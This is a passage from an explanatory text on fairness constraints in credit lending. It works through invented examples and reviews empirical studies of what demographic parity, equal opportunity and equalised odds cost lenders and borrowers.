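Whether a constraint helps group A depends on where the bank and the applicants break even, how large the groups are and how their scores are spread. Three cases with invented numbers show how these factors interact. The first two differ only in the bank's loss on a default, and the third changes the groups.

### The two groups

The bank has 1,000 applicants, 100 in group A and 900 in group B, and each has one of five scores. As in the simulation by Liu and colleagues, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default removes 150. The expected change in the score of a borrower who repays with probability p is therefore 225p − 150, which is zero at p = 2/3. The bank gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses either 4 or 10 on a default, so its expected profit per loan is 5p − 4 or 11p − 10.

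| Chance of repaying | A, per 100 | B, per 100 | Expected score change | Bank's return, loss of 4 | Bank's return, loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 50 | +63.75 | +0.75 | +0.45 |
| 0.85 | 10 | 25 | +41.25 | +0.25 | −0.65 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 10 | +18.75 | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 10 | −15 | −1 | −3.4 |
| 0.4 | 45 | 5 | −60 | −2 | −5.6 |

Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a group's risk distribution and a cut-off determine nearly every quantity of interest in debates about fairness, so these figures are enough to work out the rest. Multiplying each count by its repayment chance and adding the results gives base rates of 57.5% for A and 84.25% for B. If the bank accepts everyone in A with a repayment chance of at least 0.85, for example, it accepts 15 people, of whom 13.25 repay on average, or 23% of A's 57.5 good borrowers.

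| Lowest chance accepted | A: selection rate | A: TPR | A: FPR | A: average score change | B: selection rate | B: TPR | B: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 8% | 1% | +3.2 | 50% | 56% | 16% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 23% | 4% | +7.3 | 75% | 82% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 43% | 13% | +10.1 | 85% | 91% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 69% | 36% | +6.4 | 95% | 98% | 81% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | −20.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

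The average score changes include everyone in the group, even the people the bank refuses. Group A does best at a selection rate of 30%, where the bank accepts everyone whose score is expected to rise and nobody else. Above 55%, each percentage point lowers the average change by 0.6, so active harm begins at about 66%.

### Case 1: a default costs the bank 4

The bank breaks even at a repayment chance of 0.8. With a single threshold, it accepts applicants with the top two scores, who make up 15% of group A and 75% of group B. It earns 5 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.25 = 6.25 from group A and 9 × 43.75 = 393.75 from group B.

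| Policy | A: selection rate | A: average score change | B: selection rate | B: average score change | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 15% | +7.3 | 75% | +42.2 | 400 |
| Demographic parity | 75% | −5.6 | 75% | +42.2 | 331 |
| Equal opportunity | 55% | +6.4 | 62% | +36.9 | 342 |
| Equalised odds | 55% | +6.4 | 64% | +34.8 | 292 |

Under demographic parity, the last increase in the common selection rate, from 55% to 75%, turns group A's average gain into a loss. It adds 20 loans to people in A with a 0.4 chance of repaying, which lose the bank 40. It also lets the bank keep 180 loans in B that earn it 45, so the bank chooses the higher rate for a net gain of 5, about 1% of its profit. The 20 added borrowers in A lose 1,200 points in total, which lowers A's average change from +6.4 to −5.6.

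The harm occurs because three-quarters of B is above the bank's break-even point and nearly half of A has the lowest score. The bank can only match B's rate by lending to people in A who will probably default.

Under equal opportunity, the bank stops at a true positive rate of 69%. To reach B's original 82%, it would have to accept about 19 more people in A with a 0.4 chance of repaying, at a cost of 37. Giving up 115 profitable loans in B costs less, at 29. Each of those applicants has a 0.85 chance of repaying, so about 98 of them would have repaid.

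Equal opportunity here leaves the bank, group B and group A all worse off than the single threshold does. The bank makes 40 more loans in A. The 15 borrowers with a 0.75 chance of repaying gain 281 credit-score points in total, but the 25 with a 0.6 chance lose 375. Hu and Chen raise the problem that stricter fairness constraints can make both groups worse off, and here it occurs with only two cut-offs. This result depends on measuring welfare by credit scores. Someone who values access to credit for its own sake would point out that the single threshold refuses all 40 of these borrowers, about 26 of whom would repay.

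For equalised odds, the bank needs a pair of rates that it can achieve in both groups. Of the 1,000 applicants, 815.75 would repay and 184.25 would default, so its profit is

815.75 × TPR − 4 × 184.25 × FPR.

Group A's ROC curve is the lower one over most of its length, and it limits the choice. At the corner points of A's curve, this formula gives 252 for a true positive rate of 43%, 292 for 69%, and 79 if the bank accepts everyone. The bank therefore chooses 69%, with a false positive rate of 36%.

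Group A therefore gets the same loans as under equal opportunity. In group B, an ordinary cut-off with a true positive rate of 69% would have a false positive rate of 27%, so the bank has to accept more future defaulters to raise it to 36%. One way is to accept everyone with a 0.95 chance of repaying and hold a lottery for most of the rest, giving applicants with a chance of 0.85, 0.75 or 0.6 the same 29% probability of getting a loan. The bank makes about 13 more loans in B than under equal opportunity, but the number repaid doesn't rise.

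Philosophers and lawyers call this kind of change "levelling down", which means making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found something similar when he adjusted thresholds to equalise odds in four prediction tasks based on American census data. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. On a measure that weights successes and failures equally, the losses were 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. Very few of the adjusted models would have passed the audit's limit on lost accuracy, so they are better evidence of what the method can do than of what an auditor would approve.

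### Case 2: a default costs the bank 10

Now the bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. With a single threshold it accepts only applicants with a 0.95 chance of repaying, who make up 5% of A and 50% of B. Everything else stays the same.

| Policy | A: selection rate | A: average score change | B: selection rate | B: average score change | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
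| Single threshold | 5% | +3.2 | 50% | +31.9 | 205 |
| Demographic parity | 50% | +7.1 | 50% | +31.9 | 104 |
| Equal opportunity | 43% | +8.1 | 50% | +31.9 | 127 |
| Equalised odds | 26% | +9.3 | 33% | +20.9 | 110 |

The single threshold was the best of the four policies for group A in case 1 but is the worst here. Demographic parity, which harmed A in case 1, now more than doubles A's average gain.

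The bank's losses don't affect what a loan does to a borrower, so A's outcome curve is the same in both cases, but the policies fall at different points on it. As *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) notes, the group can gain when the bank lends to people between the borrower's break-even point and the bank's. In case 1, 15 people in A are between those points, and refusing them leaves the group 2.8 points worse off on average. In case 2 there are 25, and refusing them leaves the group 6.9 points worse off, so a constraint can recover more for the group when the bank is stricter.

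The stricter bank also lends less to B, so the constraints require a lower lending rate for A. Parity raises A's rate to 50% instead of 75%, so the bank doesn't lend to applicants with a 0.4 chance of repaying. Because A gains only 3.2 under the single threshold, its lending rate can also rise further above the rate that is best for A before the single threshold would be better for the group. That limit is about 60%, compared with 49% in case 1.

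Under demographic parity, the bank raises the common selection rate from 30% to 50% because this loses it 68 in A but preserves 81 of profit in B. Under equal opportunity, it raises A's true positive rate to B's 56% by lending to all 30 people in A's top three bands and about 13 of the 25 with a 0.6 chance of repaying. Equal opportunity is better for A than demographic parity because seven fewer people in A get a loan that would lower their score on average. Group B keeps all its loans under both rules.

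Equalised odds is the best of the four policies for A and by far the worst for B. Under it, the bank's profit is 815.75 × TPR − 1,842.5 × FPR. Profit is highest where the two ROC curves cross, at a true positive rate (TPR) of 37% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%. In A, the bank accepts everyone with a chance of repaying of 0.85 or more and about 11 of the 15 people with a 0.75 chance. In B, it refuses 154 people who each have a 0.95 chance.

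Group A benefits because the bank happens to stop close to A's best rate of 30%, which equalised odds is not designed to reach. Group B loses about 16 points for every point that A gains.

The bank needs this lottery for a different reason than in case 1. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) explains that an ordinary cut-off in each group is enough if the bank operates where the ROC curves meet. Here the bank needs a lottery in B only because 50 people in every 100 share the top score. In case 1 the chosen point was below B's curve, so even with a much finer score the bank would have had to refuse some stronger applicants while accepting weaker ones.

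Liu and colleagues found the same contrast in the 2003 credit data, using the same changes in credit score. Demographic parity did active harm to Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one. Equal opportunity and the single threshold did no active harm at either ratio.

In both cases, a bank could do better for group A by ignoring the gap in selection rates and choosing A's cut-off from the outcome curve, as Liu and colleagues propose. If it accepts everyone in A with at least a 0.75 chance of repaying and leaves B's cut-off unchanged, A's average gain is 10.1 and nobody in B loses a loan. The bank's profit is 396 in case 1 and 172 in case 2, higher than under any of the three constraints. Selection rates still differ by 45 percentage points in case 1 and 20 in case 2.

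### Case 3: a sharply divided group

The bank again loses 4 on a default and group A is again 10% of applicants, but the scores are different. In group A, 40% of people have a 0.95 chance of repaying and 60% have a 0.05 chance. Group B is split evenly between chances of 0.9 and 0.75. The base rates are 41% in A and 82.5% in B.

With a single threshold, A has a lower acceptance rate than B (40% versus 50%) but a higher true positive rate. The bank accepts 38 of A's 41 good borrowers, or 93%, and only 45 of B's 82.5, or 55%. Almost all of A's good borrowers have the high score, while many of B's have a 0.75 chance of repaying, just below the bank's break-even point.

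| Policy | A: selection rate | A: average score change | B: selection rate | B: average score change | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 40% | +25.5 | 50% | +26.3 | 255 |
| Demographic parity | 50% | +11.6 | 50% | +26.3 | 218 |
| Equal opportunity | 24% | +15.0 | 50% | +26.3 | 243 |
| Equalised odds | 39% | −8.5 | 50% | +26.3 | 180 |

To satisfy equal opportunity, the bank can raise B's true positive rate to 93% or lower A's to 55%. Raising B's rate would take about 378 more loans in B and cost 94. Lowering A's rate costs only 12, because the bank just has to refuse 16 of the 40 people in A with a 0.95 chance of repaying. Nobody in B gains from those refusals. The bank would still choose to lower A's rate if A made up any share of applicants up to about 46%.

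Demographic parity instead increases lending to A, which harms the group even more. The bank makes 10 additional loans to people with a 0.05 chance of repaying, who lose almost 139 points each on average. No constraint could have helped A in this case, because the single threshold already accepts everyone in the group who would gain and nobody who would lose.

Equalised odds is worse still. B's ROC curve is below A's everywhere between the endpoints, so the bank has to make its decisions about A as inaccurate as those about B. A's false positive rate has to match B's, which is 29%. Of every 100 people in A, the bank accepts about 23 of the 40 who are almost certain to repay and 17 of the 60 who are almost certain to default. A's average outcome falls from +25.5 to −8.5, but its selection rate barely changes, from 40% to 39%, so anyone who checked only the selection rate would miss the harm.

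A is not clearly the disadvantaged group here. Its base rate is half of B's and the bank accepts fewer of its members, but it has more people with a 0.95 chance of success, since B has none. Liu and colleagues give an example without this complication. The chance of success is proportional to the score, and the bank breaks even at a score of 4. With one of the values their example allows, 80% of A has a score of 5 and 20% has a score of 1, while 90% of B has a score of 5 and 10% has a score of 3. No cut-off accepts more of A than of B. Yet the true positive rates are 95.2% in A and 93.8% in B, so a bank that closes the gap by changing only A's selection rate lowers it from 80% to 78.75%. This harm is small, and it becomes large only when the division is as extreme as the one in case 3.

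Other rules can also hold the disadvantaged group to a higher standard. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) works through a requirement that accepted applicants succeed equally often in both groups. With a single threshold, A's accepted applicants tend to succeed less often than B's because more of them are close to the cut-off. An institution can close the gap by raising A's cut-off. In case 3, the reason for the higher standard is almost the opposite. A's accepted borrowers are safer than B's, and equal opportunity penalises A because the bank has rejected so few of A's good borrowers.

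### How much depends on the size of group A

Group A makes up 10% of applicants in all three cases, and the results for demographic parity depend on that share. The bank raises A's rate to match B's only when A's share is below a limit, which is just above 10% in each case.

| | Largest share of A at which the bank matches B's rate | A's result under parity if A is 10% | A's result if A is 12% | B's selection rate if A is 12% |
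|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 11.1% | 75%, −5.6 | 55%, +6.4 | 55% |
| Case 2 | 11.7% | 50%, +7.1 | 30%, +10.1 | 30% |
| Case 3 | 11.8% | 50%, +11.6 | 40%, +25.5 | 40% |

When A makes up 12% of applicants, parity does not actively harm A in case 1 and gives A the best possible result in the other two cases. As a result, between a tenth and a fifth of all members of group B lose loans. The same rule, applied by the same bank to the same scores, can therefore cause overlending to A or reduce lending to B, depending on whether A makes up 100 or 120 of 1,000 applicants.

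Equal opportunity has a similar but lower limit in case 1. If A made up less than about 7.9% of applicants, the bank would raise A's true positive rate to B's 82%. It would then accept 74% of A, and the group's average change would be −4.8. When A is between 7.9% and 11.1% of applicants, only parity does active harm. Below that range both rules do, and above it neither does.

The jumps would be smaller with more than five scores, but the share a researcher assumes can still matter. Valdrighi and colleagues assume in their simulation that 12% of applicants are Black, while Liu and colleagues assume 18%, although both take their scores from the 2003 credit data. The right figure for a lender is the share among its own applicants, which may differ from both.

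## What the constraints cost the institution

In the first two cases of the worked example, demographic parity cost the bank 17% and 49% of its profit. The 2017 optimality theorem shows that constraints generally leave the institution worse off, but how much depends on the applicants and on how much the institution loses from each mistake. Researchers have used real credit and crime records to estimate the loss.

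### Profit in the 2003 credit data

Hardt and colleagues calculated a bank's profit from lending to four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white). The bank breaks even at a score where 82% of people do not default, so a default costs it 82/18, or about 4.6, times what a good loan earns. It earns the most by setting a separate cut-off for each group, at the score where 82% of that group do not default.

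| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate break-even cut-off for each race | 100% |
| Same cut-off score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Using the same cut-off score for everyone costs 0.7%, because a given score implies a slightly different risk in each group. Equal opportunity costs 7.2%, less than a quarter of what demographic parity costs. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, which are expensive here because default rates differ widely between groups. Equal opportunity lets selection rates differ and lets the bank profit from its more accurate scores for white applicants. Equalised odds removes that advantage, because the bank has to classify every group as poorly as the one it predicts worst.

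Only part of this order holds in general. Any policy that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies equal opportunity, so equalised odds can never cost less. Demographic parity can cost less than either. Suppose half of each group has a 0.9 chance of repaying, while the other half has a 0.1 chance in group A and a 0.7 chance in group B. A bank that breaks even at a 0.8 chance of repayment accepts 50% of each group, so parity costs it nothing. But it accepts 90% of the borrowers in A who would repay and only 56% of those in B, so equal opportunity would reduce its profit.

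The broad measure of default probably exaggerates the difference between demographic parity and equal opportunity. If nearly everyone in both groups would repay, as the 2% default rate on new loans suggests, then each group's acceptance rate among good borrowers is almost the same as its overall acceptance rate. The two rules would then require similar cut-offs and cost similar amounts.

### Violent crime in Broward County

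Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured how much the constraints would increase crime. They used the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County, and counted a defendant as dangerous if police arrested them for a violent crime within two years. They trained their own risk model, which did not use race and was slightly more accurate than COMPAS. Every policy they compared detains 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk, so a constraint changes which defendants are detained but not how many.

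With a single cut-off, judges would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among defendants not later arrested for a violent crime, the figures are 32% and 14%. The researchers estimated what closing these gaps would cost, averaging over 100 random training and test splits of the data.

| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low-risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
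| Equal opportunity (equal detention rates among harmless defendants) | 14% | 7% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

A "low-risk" defendant is one whom a single cut-off would have released. Judges detain 300 of every 1,000 defendants. Under demographic parity, about 51 of those 300 are low-risk, and 51 riskier people go free in their place. The increase in crime is relative to the crime released defendants would commit under the single cut-off.

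In Broward County, demographic parity costs only slightly more than equal opportunity, whereas in the credit data it costs four times as much. The gaps that the two rules have to close in Broward County are similar, at 22 and 18 percentage points. The conditional version of demographic parity costs the least because it lets detention rates differ between people with different criminal records. Black defendants are more likely to have prior arrests, so the low cost partly reflects how little this version changes.

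### Lower cut-offs in lower-income neighbourhoods

Meursault, Moulton and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia found a much smaller cost in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (2022). They grouped people by neighbourhood income instead of race. They counted a neighbourhood as lower-income if its median income was below 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area, or for the state if it was outside one. About a fifth of the people in their data lived in lower-income neighbourhoods.

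The data came from the Consumer Credit Panel, which holds anonymous credit records for 5% of Americans with a credit file. The researchers sampled 1% of these people, covered 2000 to 2021, and left out anyone already in default. Among people who were up to date with their payments, 14.0% in lower-income areas and 7.8% elsewhere fell at least 90 days behind on an account within two years.

One score came from logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, and the other from XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Each model was trained on two years of data and tested on a later period, and this was repeated for test periods from 2004 to 2019. Neither model had data on where people lived, and both predicted default less accurately in lower-income areas.

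The hypothetical lender maximised the number of repaid loans minus four times the number of defaults. In the last training period, a single cut-off on the XGBoost score accepted 91% of good borrowers outside lower-income areas and 85% inside them. The lender lowered the cut-off for lower-income areas until the two rates matched, and left the other cut-off alone so that nobody elsewhere lost a loan. Across the test periods, this cost the lender about 0.6% of its profit.

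Some borrowers would be worse off too. In lower-income areas, the share of people who would get a loan and repay it rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, but the share who would get one and default rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, a summary of the research for general readers, warns that default can lead to aggressive debt collection, legal action and trouble getting credit later.

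These figures are inconsistent. For every 100 people in lower-income areas, the change adds 9.6 repaid loans and 1.8 defaults. By the study's formula, that should raise the lender's profit by 9.6 − 7.2 = 2.4, yet the study reports a loss. The 0.6% is therefore better evidence that the cost is small than of its exact size. A small cost is plausible because the lender had to close a gap of only about six percentage points, and only for a fifth of its applicants.

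Meursault and colleagues also found that a lender could more than recover the cost by improving its model. A lender using XGBoost with equal true positive rates earned just under 99.5% of the maximum, compared with just under 99% for one using logistic regression with a single cut-off. This could make the constraint easier for a lender to accept, but the constraint would still have a cost, since the lender would earn more by using XGBoost with a single cut-off.

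### What determines the cost

A formula in *The cost of fairness in classification* by Menon and Williamson (2017) helps to explain why these estimates differ so much. A constraint costs the institution something only when it reverses a decision, and the cost of each reversal depends on how far the applicant is from the break-even point. In the notation of the lending model, the cost per applicant is

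the average of (u₊ − u₋) × |p(x) − p*|,

counting zero for everyone whose decision stays the same. For a bank that gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, this is 5 × |p(x) − 0.8|. Reversing a decision costs 0.25 if the applicant has a 0.75 or 0.85 chance of repaying, and 2 if the chance is 0.4.

Menon and Williamson also show how the cost grows as a regulator demands more equality. The cost is zero up to the level of equality that the unconstrained policy already achieves. Beyond that level it is convex, so each further step towards equality costs at least as much as the one before. The bank starts with applicants close to the cut-off, who cost it little, and works outwards. If applicants are spread evenly around the cut-off and the bank moves the cut-off for only one group, halving the gap costs about a quarter as much as closing it. The convexity result applies to differences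 between rates and does not extend to ratios, such as the one in the 80% rule.

The number of decisions the bank has to reverse depends on how closely group membership and success are linked. Menon and Williamson illustrate this with people spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1. Everyone above 0 succeeds, and everyone above some point t belongs to one group. If t is 0, that group consists of exactly the people who succeed, so the bank has to reverse many decisions to treat the groups equally. As t rises, the group and the successful people overlap less, and the bank can meet stricter fairness requirements without reversing any decisions.

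The cost of parity also depends on group sizes, because under parity the bank changes the smaller group's selection rate. In the made-up example from the first section, parity costs the bank 12% of its profit if group A makes up 18% of applicants, and 43% if the groups are the same size.

Hardt and colleagues point out that the cost of equalised odds is not proportional to the size of a small group, because the bank has to make less accurate decisions about everyone else. In case 1 of the worked example, the bank would lose about a fifth of its profit under equalised odds however few people group A contained, whereas the cost of demographic parity would shrink towards zero as group A got smaller.

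The constraints usually cost a bank more when it loses more on each default. In the worked example, raising the loss from 4 to 10 cut the share of profit that the bank kept under equal opportunity from 86% to 62%, and the share also fell under the other two constraints. If a bank loses very little on a default, it may want to accept everyone, and then none of the constraints costs anything.

An institution loses nothing by satisfying equal opportunity when its predictions are perfect, but making imperfect predictions more accurate can increase the loss from the constraint if they remain imperfect. This matters for one of the main arguments for equal opportunity.

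### Does equal opportunity reward better prediction?

Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity gives institutions a reason to predict better, because institutions bear the losses from bad predictions. *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, by Fu, Aseri and colleagues, reaches the opposite conclusion using a model in which the firm chooses how much to invest in learning.

Their firm selects candidates from two groups of equal size, a protected group and a regular one. If it invests effort s and learns about a group at rate γ, good candidates' scores are spread evenly between γs and 1, and bad candidates' scores between 0 and 1 − γs. With no effort, the two ranges are identical and the score is useless. The protected group has a lower γ, so the firm learns less about that group's candidates from the same effort. As evidence for this assumption, the researchers tested XGBoost on 3,776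 loan applications from the lending site Prosper. XGBoost predicted repayment correctly for 73% of men and 65% of women.

Fu and colleagues prove that the firm never invests more under equal opportunity than it would if it had to use the same cut-off for both groups, and that it never earns more either. In their main case, subtracting the firm's revenue under one rule from its revenue under the other shows that equal opportunity costs it

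(β_p − α_p) γ_r s × [1/(1 − γ_r s) − 1/(1 − γ_p s)].

Here γ_r and γ_p are the learning rates for the regular and protected groups, α_p is the firm's potential gain from all the good candidates in the protected group, and β_p is its potential loss from all the bad ones. The model assumes β_p is at least as large as α_p, so the firm would not profit from accepting the whole group. The loss then grows with s, and equal opportunity works like a tax on learning. In a risky market, the firm may reduce its investment so much that it raises both cut-offs, leaving fewer places for both groups.

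This conclusion depends on the assumption that a single investment serves both groups. Under that assumption, the firm can't study the protected group separately, although Hardt and colleagues hope it will. To see how much this matters, suppose that in the made-up example 100 of the bank's 1,000 applicants belong to group A. The bank can pay to learn how to divide the people with a 0.7 chance of repaying into two-thirds with a 0.9 chance and one-third with a 0.3 chance.

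| Group for which the bank improves its predictions | Added profit with a single threshold | Added profit under equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | 23 |
| B only | 90 | 32 |
| Both | 100 | 42 |

Better predictions for group A are worth more than twice as much under equal opportunity. They raise A's true positive rate to 61%, almost the same as B's, so the bank no longer has to make unprofitable loans to equalize the rates. Better predictions for both groups are worth less than half as much. Group B's true positive rate rises to 85%, and to match it the bank has to lend to people in group A with a 0.4 chance of repaying. The cost of the constraint rises from 13 to 71, even though the gap the bank has to close narrows.

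The bank would pay 15 to study group A only under equal opportunity, and would pay 60 to improve the score for everyone only without the constraint. Hardt and colleagues are therefore right about investments aimed at a group that the bank predicts badly, such as collecting rent records for people with few credit accounts. Fu and colleagues have the stronger case when the investment is a better model for all applicants. Which effect is larger will vary between lenders, so a regulator can't assume that the constraint will improve predictions. The constraint's cost to the bank can also change, or even disappear, after a policy has run for some time.

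### When the cheapest policy refuses the strongest applicants

The policies considered so far mostly accept people from the highest score down. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) look for the best trade-offs among all possible decision rules, including lotteries and rules that treat groups differently. They measure fairness by comparing the groups' average benefit, which can depend on both the decision and the outcome. Their results cover partial and full equality, as well as other aims such as making the worse-off group as well off as possible.

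If the institution uses only one measure of fairness, every policy on the Pareto frontier applies a fixed threshold to the success probabilities in each group, generally at a different level for each, and uses no lottery. The proof of this theorem resembles the one from 2017, but it holds each group's average benefit fixed instead of its true positive rate. The theorem does not cover equalised odds, which uses two measures.

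However, the threshold can be an upper bound. The institution then accepts people who score below it and rejects those who score above it, who are the most likely to succeed.

Whether the frontier can include upper bounds, which refuse a group's best applicants, depends on the applicants' own break-even point, the chance of success at which acceptance neither helps nor hurts them. If acceptance is good for everyone, only ordinary cut-offs are on the frontier. This is the case under demographic parity, which counts every acceptance as an equal benefit. Equal opportunity also leads only to ordinary cut-offs. Upper bounds become possible when acceptance helps some people and hurts others, depending on their chance of success, or when a rule requires accepted applicants to succeed equally often in both groups. Suppose nobody in group A has more than an 85% chance of success, and 90% of group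 B would succeed. Any ordinary cut-off in B gives a success rate of at least 90%, so the institution can match the groups only by refusing some of B's best applicants or by accepting nobody from one group.

Wilms and Heitz give an example with two invented groups. The institution gains 1 from a success and loses 0.5 from a failure, so it breaks even at a success probability of one-third. Accepted applicants gain 1 if they succeed and lose 1 if they fail, so they break even at one-half. A medical treatment that saves the sick but has severe side effects for the healthy might have payoffs like these. Wilms and Heitz measure fairness by the gap between the groups' average benefits.

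To narrow the gap, the institution first raises the cut-off in the worse-off group, which spares some people an acceptance that would hurt them on average. It also lowers the cut-off in the better-off group until it accepts everyone there, which leaves a gap of about 0.18. To close that gap, it has to refuse people in the better-off group who would benefit. Refusing someone who is certain to succeed costs the institution 1 and reduces the group's total benefit by 1. The same reduction would take five refusals of people with a 0.6 chance of success and cost the institution 2. The institution therefore refuses the most promising people first. At full equality, this policy earns it considerably more than the best pair of ordinary cut-offs.

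This result is awkward for defenders of equality constraints, because the institution refuses the applicants whom acceptance would help most, and refusing them does nothing for the other group. A regulator could forbid upper bounds, but equality would then cost the institution more. The regulator could also tolerate some of the gap, or aim to raise the worse-off group's average instead of equalising the two. With that aim, the institution has no reason to turn away strong applicants from the better-off group.

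An upper bound on scores could also be hard to notice. Wilms and Heitz examined an algorithm that balances accuracy against equal selection rates without being given anyone's group. On the Adult census records, its decisions came close to separate thresholds for the two groups, because other features partly reveal group membership. Those thresholds were ordinary lower bounds, as the theorem predicts for equal selection rates. With a different measure of fairness, a similar algorithm might learn to refuse the strongest applicants, and nobody could tell this from its design.

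The danger is smaller in the lending model of Liu and colleagues, where the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. Wilms and Heitz's proof implies that an upper bound is then the best rule for a group only if lending has to leave that group worse off on average than refusing everyone would. Neither group loses on average under a single threshold, so a bank that starts from one never has to go that far to equalise the groups. A lender with valuable collateral is less protected from this danger, because it can profit from loans that leave the borrower worse off.

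## Whether accepting more marginal applicants helps them

A fairness constraint usually makes the bank lend to people in group A who score below its old cut-off, sometimes far below it. Whether the constraint helps the group depends on how the loans affect those people. Liu and colleagues had to assume this effect in their simulation. Economists have measured the effect of acceptance for some loans and for university places.

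### The simulation on the 2003 credit data

Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. Under this assumption, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score when the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, but not when the ratio was ten to one.

At the lower ratio, equal opportunity changed the average by about the same amount as the single threshold did. The borrower's break-even point of 0.67 was close to the bank's 0.8, so a constraint could help borrowers only a little.

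Demographic parity did harm because about two-thirds of Black people in the data had a bad outcome. Lending to all of them would have lowered their average score by about 73 points, while lending to the whole population would have raised the overall average by 12.

### What the simulation assumes about borrowers

Liu and colleagues chose the 75 and 150 points rather than estimating them from credit records. Only their ratio determines who gains. If a default lowered a credit score by as much as repayment raised it, borrowers would break even at a 0.5 chance of repaying.

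The simulation also counts every bad outcome as a result of the loan. But the records show whether someone fell badly behind on any account, and many of those people would have done so without a new loan. Suppose half of the people who default would have lost the 150 points anyway. The loan then causes an average loss of 75 points per default, and the borrower's break-even point falls to 0.5. Some of the gains would also have happened anyway, because people who repay a new loan tend to pay their other bills. Allowing for that raises the break-even point again. We therefore can't tell from the simulation how much of the harm under parity the additional loans would cause.

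The model also leaves out what borrowers gain from using the money. Someone who borrows to repair a car, keeps her job and later misses a payment counts as worse off than someone who was refused a loan and lost her job. A credit score predicts repayment and may have little to do with how well a person is living.

### Adding a cost of refusal

In the simulation, people the bank refuses keep their scores. Suppose instead that each of them loses k points. Compared with refusal, a loan is then worth 225p − 150 + k points to someone with a repayment chance of p, and the applicant's break-even point becomes

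(150 − k) / 225.

A benefit worth k points from having the money would lower the break-even point by the same amount.

The bank's decisions don't depend on k, so we can apply the penalty to the policies in case 1 of the worked example, where a default cost the bank 4. The bank refused 85% of group A under the single threshold, 45% under equal opportunity and 25% under demographic parity.

| Points lost when refused | A's average change: single threshold | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
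|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +7.3 | +6.4 | −5.6 |
| 10 | −1.2 | +1.9 | −8.1 |
| 25 | −13.9 | −4.9 | −11.9 |
| 70 | −52.2 | −25.1 | −23.1 |

At a penalty of only 3 points, equal opportunity becomes better for group A than the single threshold. Parity becomes better than the single threshold at about 22 points, but better than equal opportunity only at 60, when even a borrower with a 0.4 chance of repaying breaks even. Above about 9 points, the single threshold itself lowers the group's average, and the theorems of Liu and colleagues no longer apply.

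A penalty of 22 points is unrealistic if k measures only the credit score, but not if k also includes a lost job or a missed medical treatment. If refusal hurts poor applicants more than rich ones, as Ramnarayan argues, k is larger for poorer people and their break-even point is lower. That would justify a lower cut-off for poor applicants in both groups, and the lower cut-off would help group A more if more of its members are poor.

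### Trials with marginal borrowers

To measure the effect of a loan, researchers need to compare similar people who did and did not get one. Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, did this with a South African company that made four-month loans at an annual interest rate of 200%. The median loan was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's monthly income.

Between September and November 2004, loan officers at eight branches sorted the first-time applicants they had rejected into 705 clearly bad risks and 787 marginal ones. A computer picked 325 of the marginal applicants at random for the officers to approve. The officers, who had financial reasons to avoid bad loans, approved only 53% of them.

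Surveyors reached 626 of the 787 households six to twelve months after the applications, when the loans had already fallen due. Karlan and Zinman compared everyone the computer had picked with everyone it had not, whether or not they got a loan. This prevents the officers' choices from biasing the comparison, but it also dilutes the effect, which was roughly twice as large for people who borrowed.

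| Outcome | Difference for applicants the computer picked |
|---|---|
| Applicant has a job | +11 percentage points |
| Household income above the poverty line | +7.4 points |
| Someone in the household went hungry in the past 30 days | −5.8 points |
| Mental health (depression and stress) | 0.15 standard deviations worse |
| Average of all survey outcomes | 0.07 standard deviations better |
| Has a credit score one year later | +7.9 points |
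| Credit score, among people who have one | No clear change |

All the applicants had jobs when they applied, so the loans seem to have helped people keep them, perhaps by paying for transport or covering an emergency. The results for jobs and hunger are more certain than those for poverty and mental health, which both narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Most of the applicants the computer had not picked did not find the money elsewhere.

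These results are evidence against using the credit score as a measure of welfare. Under the simulation's formula, these marginal borrowers, with a repayment rate of 71.5%, should gain about 11 points on average. Karlan and Zinman found no clear change in scores up to two years later, though people's lives had improved in other ways. Among applicants with a score, higher scores were weakly correlated with worse survey outcomes (−0.10).

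The lender gained too, earning an estimated $32 on each marginal loan, so its usual cut-off was too strict even for its own profit. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand had to repay 1,470, so the lender gained 470 from a repaid loan and lost at most 1,000 on a default. The loss was therefore at most about twice the gain, compared with 4 or 10 times in the simulation, and the lender would break even at a repayment probability of 0.68 before staff costs. The true break-even point may be lower, because some defaulters repay part of what they owe.

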